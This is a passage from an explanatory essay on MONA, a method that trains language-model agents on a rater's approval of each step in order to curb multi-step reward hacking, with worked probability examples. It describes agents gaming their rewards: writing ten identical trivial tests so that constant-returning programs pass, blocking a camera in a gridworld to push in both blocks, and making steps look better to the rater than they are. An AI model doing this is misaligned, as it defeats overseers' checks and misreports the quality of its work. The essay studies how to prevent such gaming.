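# Learning from observations during an episode when an agent is trained only on approval of each step

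## Training an agent on approval of each step

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers increasingly use this method to turn language models into agents, which carry out a task through many actions instead of answering one question. The score can measure how the task turned out, or it can measure how good each step looked to a judge when the agent took it, regardless of what happened afterwards. Scoring each step this way removes a reason for the agent to rig its own results, but the agent can then learn only what the judge can recognise as good before seeing the results.

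An agent repairing a failing program might open a source file, run the tests, read an error message, change a line, run the tests again and submit the result. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. An observation is what the environment returns after an action, such as the error message, and the agent's history is everything it has done and observed so far. The policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action given its history. In a language model, the policy is encoded in the network's weights, which training changes.

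A step is a stretch of the agent's activity that receives one rating. Designers choose its length, which might be a single command or an hour of work. In an interview with Filan, David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the example of letting an agent work for an hour and judging whether its approach is a good one, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the final result. The rater, or overseer, is whoever judges the step, and may be a person, a group or another model.

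Now suppose the repair agent gets a single score at the end for the share of tests that pass. This score is an outcome reward. Opening the right file early on brings no immediate reward, but ordinary reinforcement learning still strengthens that step because success followed it. This strengthening of earlier steps by later results is called outcome credit. Reinforcement learning gets most of its power from outcome credit, because nobody has to know why a step like opening that file helped.

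### Two objectives

At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that picks the action with the highest value of

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the situation at step *i* (for a language-model agent, roughly its history), *a* is the action being considered and *T* is the last step. The first term is the reward for this step. The second is the expected sum of all later rewards, averaged over the ways the rest of the episode might go. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, lets designers give distant rewards less weight.

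Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the second term. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, picks the action with the highest value of

$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

The term *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward from the task at this step. The term *r<sup>A</sup>* is the approval, which is the rater's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, given without waiting to see what happens. Unlike the first formula, which includes the later rewards that actually arrive during training, the second accounts for the future only through the rater's estimate.

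The name contains both "myopic" and "non-myopic" because training adjusts each step only by its own score, never by later ones, while the score can take later consequences into account. An agent trained this way therefore need not behave short-sightedly. In *MONA*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call planning learned from later scores foresight-via-optimization and planning learned from the rater's own foresight foresight-via-reward. MONA relies entirely on the second. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the rater's score equaled the true expected future reward under the best possible play, the myopic agent would learn the best possible policy. Real raters' scores are less accurate, and all the performance MONA loses comes from that inaccuracy.

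The formula still includes the immediate reward. When the repair agent submits its program and the tests run, the share of tests that pass can be the immediate reward for that last step. Lindner told Filan that one can think of this term as mostly an evaluation of outcomes, often zero until the end. So MONA permits a score based on a result, but does not use that score to reward the steps that came before.

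Training on approval of each step requires only a small change in practice. The agent runs through its episodes as usual. The training software then splits each episode into single-step episodes, attaches an approval score to each, and performs the ordinary update. Because each step is treated as its own episode, later scores don't affect the training on that step.

### Why cut off later results

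Training on approval of each step is meant to prevent reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. A code-repair agent could delete the failing test, but a rater who reads the deletion will mark it down. A subtler agent might spend an early step "tidying" the test suite so that an almost empty fix passes several steps later. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, where the high return requires at least two of the steps together and none of them is enough alone.

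Outcome credit rewards the tidying step every time the trick works, even if nobody has noticed the trick. The usual remedy is to patch the reward once someone spots the bad behaviour, so it does nothing about behaviour that nobody spots. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that was working on AI for literature review, argues more generally that designers score proxies because they cannot write down everything they want. It warns that, with enough optimisation, a system will raise its scores by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier.

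Under MONA, the tidying step, in which the agent rewrites the tests, is scored on its own. This works even if the rater doesn't uncover the agent's plan, as long as rewriting the tests looks no better than honest work as a contribution to repairing the program. A rater who merely finds the rewriting odd will score it lower, and the benefit several steps later can't make up the difference.

Farquhar and colleagues formalize this with a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that quantity, to a reward that counts for that decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these chains run through every later state to every later reward. MONA counts only the current step's immediate reward and approval, so the chains end at that step.

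In the same diagram, a chain still leads from the agent's action to the rater's approval, so the agent has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is. MONA does not remove this incentive. *MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* argues that a single step gives an agent less room for deception and does less damage when it goes wrong. The paper calls this argument pragmatic and offers no guarantee, because steps that each look best to the rater might add up to a hack by accident, and a model might have picked up goals from outside this training.

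### The Test-driven Development experiment

The test-tampering story is similar to an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues called Test-driven Development. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each episode had two steps. First, the agent read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. Then, while able to see those tests, it wrote a program to solve the problem.

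A frozen copy of the same model rated the tests from 0 to 1. The researchers instructed it to check whether each test was valid and correct, but did not mention coverage, meaning whether the tests together captured the problem. The program's score was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for each character of code. This setup imitates a developer who cannot fully check the work and relies on the agent for part of the checking. The researchers also kept ten to twenty good tests per problem out of training to check whether the programs really worked.

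Both methods got the same scores for the same behaviour. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also used the program's score to train the test-writing step, and MONA did not. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on the held-out tests. The transcripts show how this happened. After 300 to 400 training updates, both agents were writing better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising letters in each word of a string, it tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences. By about 500 updates, when asked for a function that sorts a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while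 the MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on programs that return a constant.

This is good evidence that outcome credit gave the agent an incentive to write trivial tests, since nothing else differed between the two methods. Both agents came across this trick during training, so the MONA agent didn't avoid adopting it just because it never found it.

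The result is weaker evidence about what approval can teach. Filan pointed out to Lindner that if the rater scores only correctness, ten copies of a trivial test deserve full marks, and MONA gives the agent no reason to write anything better. Lindner answered that the model did not initially tend to write trivial tests and that MONA would not make it start. He added that the rating model probably gave fuller tests higher scores despite its instructions, and that this was probably the main reason for the result. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner thinks the imperfect rater is more realistic, because a human would also find ten identical tests strange. That seems right, but it means that the result came partly from a rater that applied slightly broader criteria than the official description of the experiment suggests.

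Other features of the set-up made a clear result more likely. The researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution, because otherwise it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. They acknowledge that this affects learning in subtle ways. The length penalty typically took between 0.2 and 1.0 off a program's reward, against a maximum of 1 for passing every test, which gave the agent an unusually strong incentive to write short, empty programs. The penalty also limited a single-step hack that appeared in some runs, where the agent wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. Lindner described the experiments to Filan as model organisms, built to make a particular failure visible, and conceded that nobody would build a coding agent this way.

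### Where the idea and its names come from

The ordinary agent in that experiment cheated even though it received a score for each step. This matters because the terminology is easy to confuse.

The idea behind MONA dates back at least to 2014, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after long thought, instead of pursuing a goal of its own. In 2022 Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, the forum version of the essay already mentioned, gave the idea its second name by distinguishing process-based systems from outcome-based ones. It defines process-based systems as having "direct supervision of reasoning steps" and outcome-based systems as having supervision of final results. In one of Ought's examples, developers could train a business adviser on the returns its decisions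 produced, which selects for decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a well-equipped supervisor.

The idea then spread mostly through conversation. Holden Karnofsky, who says he got it mainly from Christiano, explained it to Steven Byrnes over a long comment thread. Byrnes's essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* reduces Karnofsky's version to a rule: never pass a training signal back through a sequence in which the agent acted on the world and the consequences played out. Byrnes thought Ought's version relied instead on limiting how much opaque computation happens at a time. In January 2025 he added a note that the idea was now also called MONA. A co-author of the MONA paper, replying under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, agreed that it was the same idea and traced it to Christiano and to Jonathan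 Uesato, who had worked on process supervision and related methods.

Meanwhile, people had begun to use "process supervision" more loosely. Uesato and others in 2022, and Hunter Lightman and others in 2023, studied scores for individual reasoning steps. According to Lindner, people who now speak of process supervision in training reasoning models typically mean that each step gets a score and the training still optimises the sum. Because the scores are summed, a step again gets credit for what happens after it, so the agent learns to follow a process that looks good and also sets up a high score later. This is how the ordinary agent came to write its ten identical tests. The new name was partly an attempt to mark the difference. When Filan asked how long the name would keep its meaning, Lindner said "maybe like two years".

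### The price

MONA stops an agent from learning strategies that nobody understands, whether they are harmful or excellent. If a way of repairing programs works for reasons no rater can foresee, its steps get no extra approval and the agent does not learn it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They think a MONA agent would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn a move like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which at first looked like a blunder to top players. People disagree about how large the loss would be in ordinary work, and Byrnes expects it to be very large for advanced systems.

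For this reason the paper recommends against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, except where even a low rate of disguised failure is intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch everything. It considers those systems weak enough that developers could still detect and patch reward hacking, and it recommends trying better monitoring first. Otherwise, the paper intends MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

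But the drawback may be smaller than it looks, because a result can reach an agent in two ways. When a test fails, the training procedure can lower the score for the steps that led to the failure. The error message can also appear in the agent's history, where the agent can read it before choosing its next step. MONA blocks the first route for everything but the current step and leaves the second open. The agent in Test-driven Development barely used the second route, since it wrote its tests and its program without ever seeing a test run. A rater who doesn't know where the bug is can still approve of running the tests to find it. The remaining question is whether an agent can use results it observes during an episode when those results can't affect the reward for earlier steps.

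## Not knowing the facts and not knowing which plans work

A rater who doesn't know where a bug is may still know that running the tests is a good way to find it, and approve of that step. Another rater may know exactly where the bug is and still prefer a bad way of fixing it. Only the second rater will give the agent bad scores, so how much an agent loses by training on approval depends on whether its rater doesn't know the facts or doesn't know which plans work.

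### Where a rating can go wrong

Let θ stand for a feature of the world that neither the rater nor the agent can see directly, such as which of two modules contains the bug. The rater and the agent share a history *h*, and that history supports some probability for each possible value of θ, written *p*(θ | *h*). Let *Q*(θ, *h*, *a*) be the result to expect if θ has a given value, the agent takes action *a*, and it then carries on sensibly with whatever it observes. The true expected value of the action is the average over the possible values of θ:

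$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{\theta}p(\theta\mid h)\,Q(\theta,h,a)$$

"True" here means correct given only that history, so the action with the highest true expected value can still turn out badly.

Real raters don't compute sums like this, but writing a rater's score in the same form helps to locate mistakes:

$$R(h,a)=\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\,\hat Q(\theta,h,a)$$

Here *b* is the rater's belief about the hidden feature θ, and *Q̂* is the rater's opinion of how well each action would work for each value of θ. Factual ignorance means that *b* is spread over several values of θ and some observation would narrow it. Planning ignorance means that the rater ranks the actions wrongly despite believing the right things about θ, because *Q̂* is wrong or because the rater combines *b* and *Q̂* badly. A rater can also be misinformed, meaning that *b* doesn't match what the history supports.

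The rater only has to rank the actions correctly for the best one to get the most approval, so overrating every action by the same amount does no harm. The rater also doesn't need to be able to invent good plans. Lindner told Filan that he finds evaluating research proposals far easier than writing them, and that he often thinks a student's idea is great although he would not have come up with it. If he is right about those ideas, he has no planning ignorance about them in this sense.

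Not knowing the facts therefore doesn't by itself cause rating errors. If the rater's beliefs match the evidence and the rater judges each case correctly, *R* equals *Q*, however uncertain the rater is about θ. The highest-scoring action may well be to make an observation.

This conclusion fits the proof by Farquhar and colleagues that ideal approval scores lead a myopic agent to the best policy. Their proof covers tasks where the agent can see its whole situation, but the argument also works with hidden features if the history replaces the situation, because the history determines the odds of each next observation. The rater then needs to get the averages right but doesn't need to know θ. The resulting agent will do worse than one that could see θ, but training on outcomes couldn't do better with the same observations.

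Logicians have a related way to describe someone who lacks a fact but has a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives the example of a patient whose symptom has one of two causes, each of which needs a different medicine. One doctor can run a test but cannot interpret the result, while a second doctor, in another city, can interpret it and prescribe. Neither knows how to cure the patient alone, but the first knows how to enable the second to do it.

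In the logic behind this example, someone knows how to reach a goal if a single plan works in every situation they cannot rule out. A doctor who doesn't know the cause of an illness doesn't know which medicine to give, even if there is a medicine for each cause. "Test, then prescribe according to the result" is a single plan that works for both causes. For an agent that forgets nothing and can make its plans depend on what it learns, the logic includes the rule that if the agent knows how to learn how to reach a goal, it already knows how to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rule fails for skills. For example, someone who knows how to hire a swimming coach may still not know how to swim.

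The example of the two doctors also shows two ways to score an observation. Farquhar and colleagues describe one kind of approval in which raters ask whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. A first doctor who rated this way would see no use in a test that only a colleague can interpret. In another kind, the rater estimates how useful the action is, assuming the agent will continue the task. They consider the first kind among the safest but probably too restrictive, and expect the second to often be the right choice. The second matters a great deal for an agent that reads scans or error logs better than its rater does, although the rater must then judge how the agent will interpret the result.

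### Telling the rater the facts

To find out which kind of ignorance a rater has, an experimenter can pause an episode, tell the rater every fact that the agent could observe before the episode ends, and ask for a ranking of the next steps. This removes the uncertainty in *b*, so any remaining error must lie in *Q̂*. If the ranking is now right, the rater lacked only facts; if it is still wrong, the rater has planning ignorance.

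The right ranking usually changes after this briefing. A rater who knows which module contains the bug should rank the repair above another test run, so the rater's ranking has to be compared with the best steps for someone who knows the facts. The briefing must leave out how the episode turned out, since anyone can pick the better plan after hearing which one succeeded. The comparison also needs an independent source for the right ranking. A strong program can provide one for a board game, as can carefully written tests for code, but a business plan may have no such source.

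The briefing is for diagnosis and shouldn't be used to produce training scores. Farquhar and colleagues require that approval not depend on direct observations of what the agent's action caused, and a rater who has heard the later results could easily violate that requirement.

A rater who passes the test may still fail to recognise a useful observation when the agent needs one, just as a doctor might treat every diagnosis correctly and still order useless scans. The test can't detect this weakness because a rater who knows everything has no reason to look at anything. To catch it, one can withhold some of the facts from the rater and check how the rater ranks the observation that would reveal them.

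### From slot machines to business plans

An agent that can play either of two slot machines with unknown odds lacks only facts, because anyone who knew the odds could say which machine to play. The agent can infer the odds only from wins and losses, so the number of plays in an episode limits how much it can find out. A bug with two possible causes is similar, provided that the rater can recognise the right repair for each.

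In Go the whole position is on the board, so there are no hidden facts to tell the rater, and a rater who misjudges a move will go on misjudging it. Filan, who follows computer Go, described opening moves that human players thought were bad until they saw programs play them. The players had all the facts but hadn't worked out the consequences. A player would see what looked like a strong reply, but the program would answer it with a move the player hadn't considered. After a few such exchanges, the reply looked weaker and the opening move looked better. Filan said that looking about ten moves ahead was often enough to correct the mistake, in a game of around 200 moves.

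Filan suggested using a good amateur's judgement as the approval signal for a Go program and seeing how far the program could surpass the amateur. Because Go players can see the whole board, the experiment would measure only the effect of not knowing which plans work. A second proof by Farquhar and colleagues shows that if the approval for each move equals the true expected result of the amateur playing on from there, an agent that always picks the move with the highest approval does at least as well as the amateur. The proof doesn't show how much better the agent would do, and real amateurs misjudge even their own chances from a given position.

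Farquhar and colleagues did test faulty judgement in a much smaller world, where hidden facts played no part. In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a grid is meant to push only one of two blocks into a hole. It gains 1 point for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block entering the hole, but the agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with a block and then pushing both blocks in. The researchers based the approval scores on the values of a policy that did the task as intended, and added noise of varying strength.

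The myopic agent behaved as intended more consistently when the approval was more accurate. When approval was very noisy, the agent performed well only if training counted rewards from more than one step ahead, but there was still a setting at which it did the task well without cheating. This is encouraging, though noise is probably a mild form of planning ignorance. A Go player who misunderstands an opening undervalues it every time, so collecting more of that player's ratings doesn't cancel the error.

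Many practical tasks involve both kinds of ignorance. Suppose an agent has to choose the few compounds out of a thousand that are worth developing into a drug. Its rater believes that a compound that binds to a certain protein will help patients. A laboratory screen can show which compounds bind, and the rater can use the results to rank them. But if blocking the protein doesn't help patients, the rater will confidently approve the wrong compounds, and no result from the screen will reveal the mistake.

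Business plans are even harder to judge, because a rater who has all the costs, competitors' prices and survey results the agent can look up may still misjudge an unfamiliar plan. Filan imagined a case where a simulator predicts excellent results from a strange business plan and the rater doesn't believe it, which makes the agent perform worse. Lindner had just defended such scepticism as a protection. If a simulation showed people that they would take a mind-altering chemical and then approve of the outcome, they could distrust that approval, whereas someone who had already taken the chemical might not. The rater's doubts can therefore block both manipulative plans and plans that are merely unusual.

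### Raters who are sure and wrong

A rater who doesn't know a fact can score steps well only if they realize they might be wrong. Suppose an agent is connecting a shop's website to a payment service, and the rater feels sure which date format the service expects. Reading the documentation takes one minute, and using the wrong format wastes two hours, so reading is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 120. If the evidence supports a chance of 1 in 5, reading saves an average of 23 minutes, after subtracting the minute it takes. But a rater who puts the chance at 1 in 500 will score reading the documentation as a waste of time.

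This misinformed rater would give the right ranking if told the facts, since anyone who hears the correct format knows what to do with it. But training on this rater's scores won't teach the agent to read the documentation, so the correct format may never come up. When the format matters, the scores are as bad as those of a rater who doesn't know which plans work.

The remedies take less effort, though. The wrong format may produce an error message. The rater can read it in the history and reconsider before scoring the next step. The agent may also know something the rater doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the rater scores it, but warn that this can make reward hacking within a single step more likely. A third remedy is a rule that raters approve quick checks even when they feel sure of the answer. This rule can catch mistakes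 that nobody suspects.

Some false beliefs persist because they prevent the observations that would correct them. A rater who is certain that customers hate phone calls will never approve one, and so never sees a customer respond well to a call.

Other facts become known too late for the agent to use. An agent that drafts a sales contract in an afternoon can't observe whether the customer renews it a year later, so the briefing would leave out the renewal. If the rater consistently misjudges which contracts customers will renew, that error therefore counts as planning ignorance, even though it would become apparent later.

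A longer episode lets the agent learn some of these facts without requiring longer steps. The agent can send a message, wait a week, read the reply and choose what to do next. The reply doesn't change the rater's score for the original message, so myopic training works the same way whether the wait lasts a second or a week.

### Consequences nobody has worked out

The Go players who misjudged an opening had all the facts but didn't know what followed from them. Standard formal theories of knowledge can't represent such people. In those theories, people know whatever is true in every situation they can't rule out, so they know every logical consequence of what they know. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces it to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. On these theories, anyone who knows the rules of chess also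 knows whether White can force a win. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who gives this example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), supposes that playing chess perfectly would take something like 10<sup>60</sup> computational steps.

*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) raises a similar objection to models of people who work with automated machines: the standard definition credits those people with far more knowledge than anyone could expect of them. This matters for raters because *Q*(*h*, *a*) follows from the history and how the world works, so a logically omniscient rater who knew how the world works could never rank actions wrongly. Planning ignorance exists because real raters have mistaken ideas about how the world works, or have not worked out enough of the consequences of correct ones.

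Aaronson suggests that much of what people call knowledge is having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but struggle to name the prime factors of 1591, although both answers contain the same information. Judging a plan may differ from finding one in the same way, which would explain how Lindner can recognise good proposals that he couldn't have written.

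Another of Aaronson's examples is the question of whether 432,150 is prime. The question is trivial for someone who notices that the number ends in 0, but hard for someone who treats it as just another large number. Likewise, a rater can know a good method and fail to notice that it applies. Aaronson doesn't think his approach solves the problem, and says the theory of computation hasn't come close to a satisfying formal account of knowledge.

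Halpern, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, examined four approaches to logical omniscience and asked how to choose between them for a given application. Two of them describe familiar failings of raters. In the awareness approach, people know only the consequences they are aware of. This fits a rater who has never thought of a promising step, and a sentence of explanation from the agent might be enough to help. In the algorithmic approach, people know what they can work out with the procedure they have. This fits a rater with ten minutes per step, who may need more time or better tools. Philosophers are still proposing alternatives, such as the logic in Hawke, Özgün and Berto's *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2019), where the content of a sentence includes its subject matter as well as the conditions under which it is true.

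Developers can help raters reason better without showing them any outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects, even if these take much longer than the task, because the scoring can happen afterwards. A market's traders mostly add reasoning. However, Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders might foresee that a hidden trick will earn a high reward and raise their prediction without mentioning the trick, so the rater would approve it unknowingly.

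The agent can also work out the consequences of known facts during the episode. Suppose it has to plan a day of deliveries and has a program that finds short routes. The shortest route follows from the addresses and the road map, but nobody has calculated it. The rater can approve running the program without knowing the answer, just as with looking up an address. An agent that may consult a strong chess program can look up the best move in the same way, so a chess position is a case of pure planning ignorance only for an agent without such a program.

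### Whether the distinction collapses

This last example supports an objection to the distinction. "Cold emails work in this market" is a claim about a plan, but it is also a fact about the world, and any claim about which plan is best can be put in this form. If θ includes whether plan A works better than plan B, a rater who doesn't know which to prefer is uncertain about θ, so planning ignorance is a kind of factual ignorance.

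The objection is right that the formulas don't limit what θ may include. But uncertainty counts as factual ignorance only if an observation could reduce it, and a rater can approve that observation only if the agent can make it in time and with a reasonable amount of resources. So for any claim about a plan, one has to ask what the agent could observe, what resources the observation would take, and which decision it has to come before.

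Suppose the agent can send two hundred cold emails on Monday and count the replies on Friday, before it commits the rest of its budget. Its rater doesn't need to know whether cold emails work, only that a small trial is worth the money. If sales take nine months and the agent must commit the budget this week, the same uncertainty becomes planning ignorance, because the scores depend on the rater's guess. For a merger of two companies, there may be no small trial to run, so the agent can observe whether the plan works only by carrying it out, when it is too late to inform the decision.

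It also matters how often the agent has to learn the same thing. A Go program trained on wins and losses can learn how good an opening is over a million games and use that knowledge in every later game. An agent that could learn this only from observations during an episode would have to start again in each game, and no single game is long enough to learn it.

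## How observations inform an agent whose training ignores outcomes

Suppose a program has crashed, and crashes like this one have cause A 60% of the time and cause B 40%. Each cause has its own fix, which doesn't work on the other, and the agent can apply only one fix before handing the program back. Before choosing a fix, it can run a diagnostic test at most once. The test identifies the right cause 90% of the time, whichever cause that is. A working program is worth 1, a broken one is worth 0, and running the test subtracts 0.05 for the time and computing it uses.

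If the agent acts without testing, it does best with fix A, which works 60% of the time. If it runs the test and applies the fix for the cause the test indicates, it succeeds 90% of the time, which is worth 0.85 after subtracting the penalty for testing. Step approval can train the agent to test first and follow the result, even though its weight updates never depend on whether a program ended up working.

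### One test, followed through training

When the agent runs the test, the rater has to score that choice without knowing what the test will show. A rater who works through the figures above gives the test 0.85, fix A 0.60 and fix B 0.40. Training then makes the agent more likely to run the test, based only on these scores.

The environment now returns a result, which enters the history. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the named cause is the true one:

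$$P(A\mid\text{test names }A)=\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1}=\frac{0.54}{0.58}\approx0.93$$

$$P(B\mid\text{test names }B)=\frac{0.4\times0.9}{0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.1}=\frac{0.36}{0.42}\approx0.86$$

Next the agent chooses a fix, and the rater scores it after reading the same test result. If the test indicated B, fix B should now score 0.86 and fix A 0.14, although fix A looked better before the test.

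| What the history contains | Score for fix A | Score for fix B | Score for running the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| The test named A | 0.93 | 0.07 | not available |
| The test named B | 0.14 | 0.86 | not available |

The scores in the last two rows leave out the cost of the test, which the agent has already paid.

Approval must not depend on what the scored action caused. The rater can still use the test result here, because it came from running the test and this score trains only the choice of fix.

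Training repeats this over many episodes. In 1,000 of them, the test indicates A about 580 times and B about 420. An agent that always applies fix A scores badly in the 420 B episodes, so training favours a policy that reads the result and applies the matching fix. About 900 of the programs then work, but training does not use information about which ones.

The rater had to know that each fix works for its own cause, roughly how common the causes are, roughly how reliable and expensive the test is, and that the agent would act on the result, but not which cause was present, what the test would show or whether the fix worked. The estimates can be quite poor. The test still gets the highest score if the rater puts the chance of cause A anywhere between 15% and 85%. If the rater has the right odds, the test gets the highest score as long as the rater believes it is right more than 65% of the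 time. But if the rater expects the agent to apply fix A whatever the test shows, testing is worth only 0.55, and the rater will prefer acting at once.

Later observations can also limit the damage from a bad rating. In a reply under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah described an agent that is booking a restaurant table and clicks on "Menu" because an inattentive overseer approved it. The overseer can then see the menu page in the history, and so should approve going back and clicking on "Book". Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He was discussing fairly weak systems and took no position on how the agent would compare with one trained on outcomes. His example also depends on a mistake that is easy to notice and undo.

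The rater has to understand the history as well as have access to it. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory tempers its steel at. The question might be excellent, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell it apart from thousands of similar questions that lead nowhere. Byrnes concludes that auditing such a step could take about as much work as redoing the project up to that point. This is less of a problem for a language-model agent whose reasoning and observations are all in a transcript, since another model can read the whole transcript before scoring. It remains a problem for anything the agent has worked out but not written down.

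### What stays in the weights and what stays in the history

The crash agent learns in two ways. Training changes its weights, which come to encode the general rule "apply the fix for the cause that the test identifies". The test result changes only its history, from which the agent infers that this program probably has cause B. Changing behaviour in response to the history is called inference-time learning, and it works just as well after training has ended and the weights are fixed.

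The two kinds of learning also differ in how long they last. The agent keeps the rule after the episode ends but loses the test result, so it starts the next crash at 60 to 40 odds again.

Observations can correct the agent's beliefs about the program in front of it while leaving a bad rule in place, because a single test result gives no evidence of how reliable the test is. Suppose everyone believes the test is right 90% of the time, but it is actually right 55% of the time. Following it then succeeds in 55% of episodes, which is worth 0.50 after the penalty for testing, so the agent would do better to apply fix A at once. An agent trained on outcomes would receive less reward on average when it tested, and would eventually stop. The approval-trained agent will keep testing and following the results until the rater discovers the mistake.

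### Treating the history as the state

Farquhar and colleagues proved their result about ideal approval for a Markov decision process, in which the agent always sees the current state, and the state and action together determine the probability of what happens next. The crash agent can't see the state, because the cause of the crash is hidden.

The standard model for tasks with hidden facts is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with the example of a robot navigating an office building. The robot is almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but doesn't know which. The model extends a Markov decision process with a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation given the action and the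 resulting state.

The robot can't choose actions by state, but it can choose them by its belief state, which is a probability for each possible state. Kaelbling and colleagues update this belief with Bayes' rule after every action and observation, as in the two calculations for the crash. They point out that the belief state summarises everything in the history that bears on the current state, so knowing more about the past wouldn't help the agent earn more reward. Beliefs therefore behave like the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, and so do complete histories, since a history determines the belief.

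This makes it possible to write the task without mentioning hidden states. From history *h*, action *a* leads to observation *o* with probability *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*), and the new history is *h* with *a* and *o* added to the end. In a task of limited length without discounting, the value of a history under the best possible play is

$$V^*(h)=\max_a\Big[r(h,a)+\sum_o P(o\mid h,a)\,V^*(h,a,o)\Big]$$

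where *r*(*h*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward. The sum is the average value of the histories that the action might lead to. For the test, it is 0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.86, or 0.90. Adding the immediate reward of −0.05 gives 0.85.

Farquhar and colleagues call approval ideal when it equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy. Their proof is short. With ideal approval, the MONA agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future value. An optimal policy picks its actions by the same sum, so the two policies are equally good. If histories take the place of states, ideal approval becomes

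$$r^A(h,a)=\sum_o P(o\mid h,a)\,V^*(h,a,o)$$

and the proof goes through unchanged. The theorem therefore carries over to tasks with hidden facts. Neither paper states this result; it is an inference from combining the two, and it needs several assumptions.

For the agent to act optimally, the rater's score has to be correct given the history, which requires the rater to estimate correctly how useful each possible result would be to an agent that made the best use of it. Training also has to visit all the histories that matter and find the highest-scoring action in each. "Optimal" here means optimal according to the task's reward. If that reward has a loophole, the best possible play exploits it, and a rater who accurately reported the value of that play would teach the agent to exploit it too.

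The agent must also be able to use everything relevant in its history, which is harder when it runs longer than its memory allows and has to work from its own notes. Farquhar and colleagues tested a small version of this problem in an experiment called Loan Application. The agent first summarises an application, then decides whether to grant the loan, seeing only the summary. The reward for the summary did not depend on whether it kept the useful facts. Lindner told Filan that the agent did well anyway, probably because the applications were short and it could repeat everything that seemed relevant. He expected worse results with long applications and a limit on the summary, and suggested that a rater could score whether the summary contained everything needed for the decision.

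Real scores are never ideal, but the same reasoning limits the loss that small errors can cause. If every score is within ε of the correct value, the agent never chooses an action that is more than 2ε worse than the best one. Over *T* steps, the total loss is therefore at most 2ε*T*. This bound is small for the two steps of the crash example, but it grows with the length of the task. With 100 steps and scores that are off by up to 0.01, the bound is 2, which is more than the value of the whole task.

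### The benefit of a look comes after its step has ended

In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending with a reward or with a response from the environment that the policy could take into account. A test result is such a response, so running the test is a complete step. The test's immediate reward is −0.05, and its benefit comes in the next step, when the agent chooses the right fix. Myopic training doesn't credit the test with that later benefit. Without approval, the agent would compare −0.05 for testing with an average of 0.60 for fix A, so it would never test.

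So under this definition, the rater's foresight is the only thing that can reward a look.

The rater also has to keep the uncertainty in mind. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that acting on the most probable state isn't enough, because an agent that is lost may need to read a map or ask for directions. A rater who assumes cause A, like the rater who felt sure of the date format, will see no point in testing.

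Byrnes thinks that an agent trained this way will be especially bad at choosing actions for the information they provide. In his example, an AI working on laser sensors for cars says it is unsure about a safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't see whether the AI is really unsure or already knows the rule, and training rewards it for whatever request looks best. He argues that this training can at most produce an agent that makes the enquiries that seem useful to the auditor, which may not be the ones that would resolve its own confusion.

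The objection is weak for the crash, where the agent and the rater have the same information and neither knows the cause. It is strongest when the agent knows much more or much less than its history shows, for example because it learned the safety rule in earlier training.

### Steps with observations inside them

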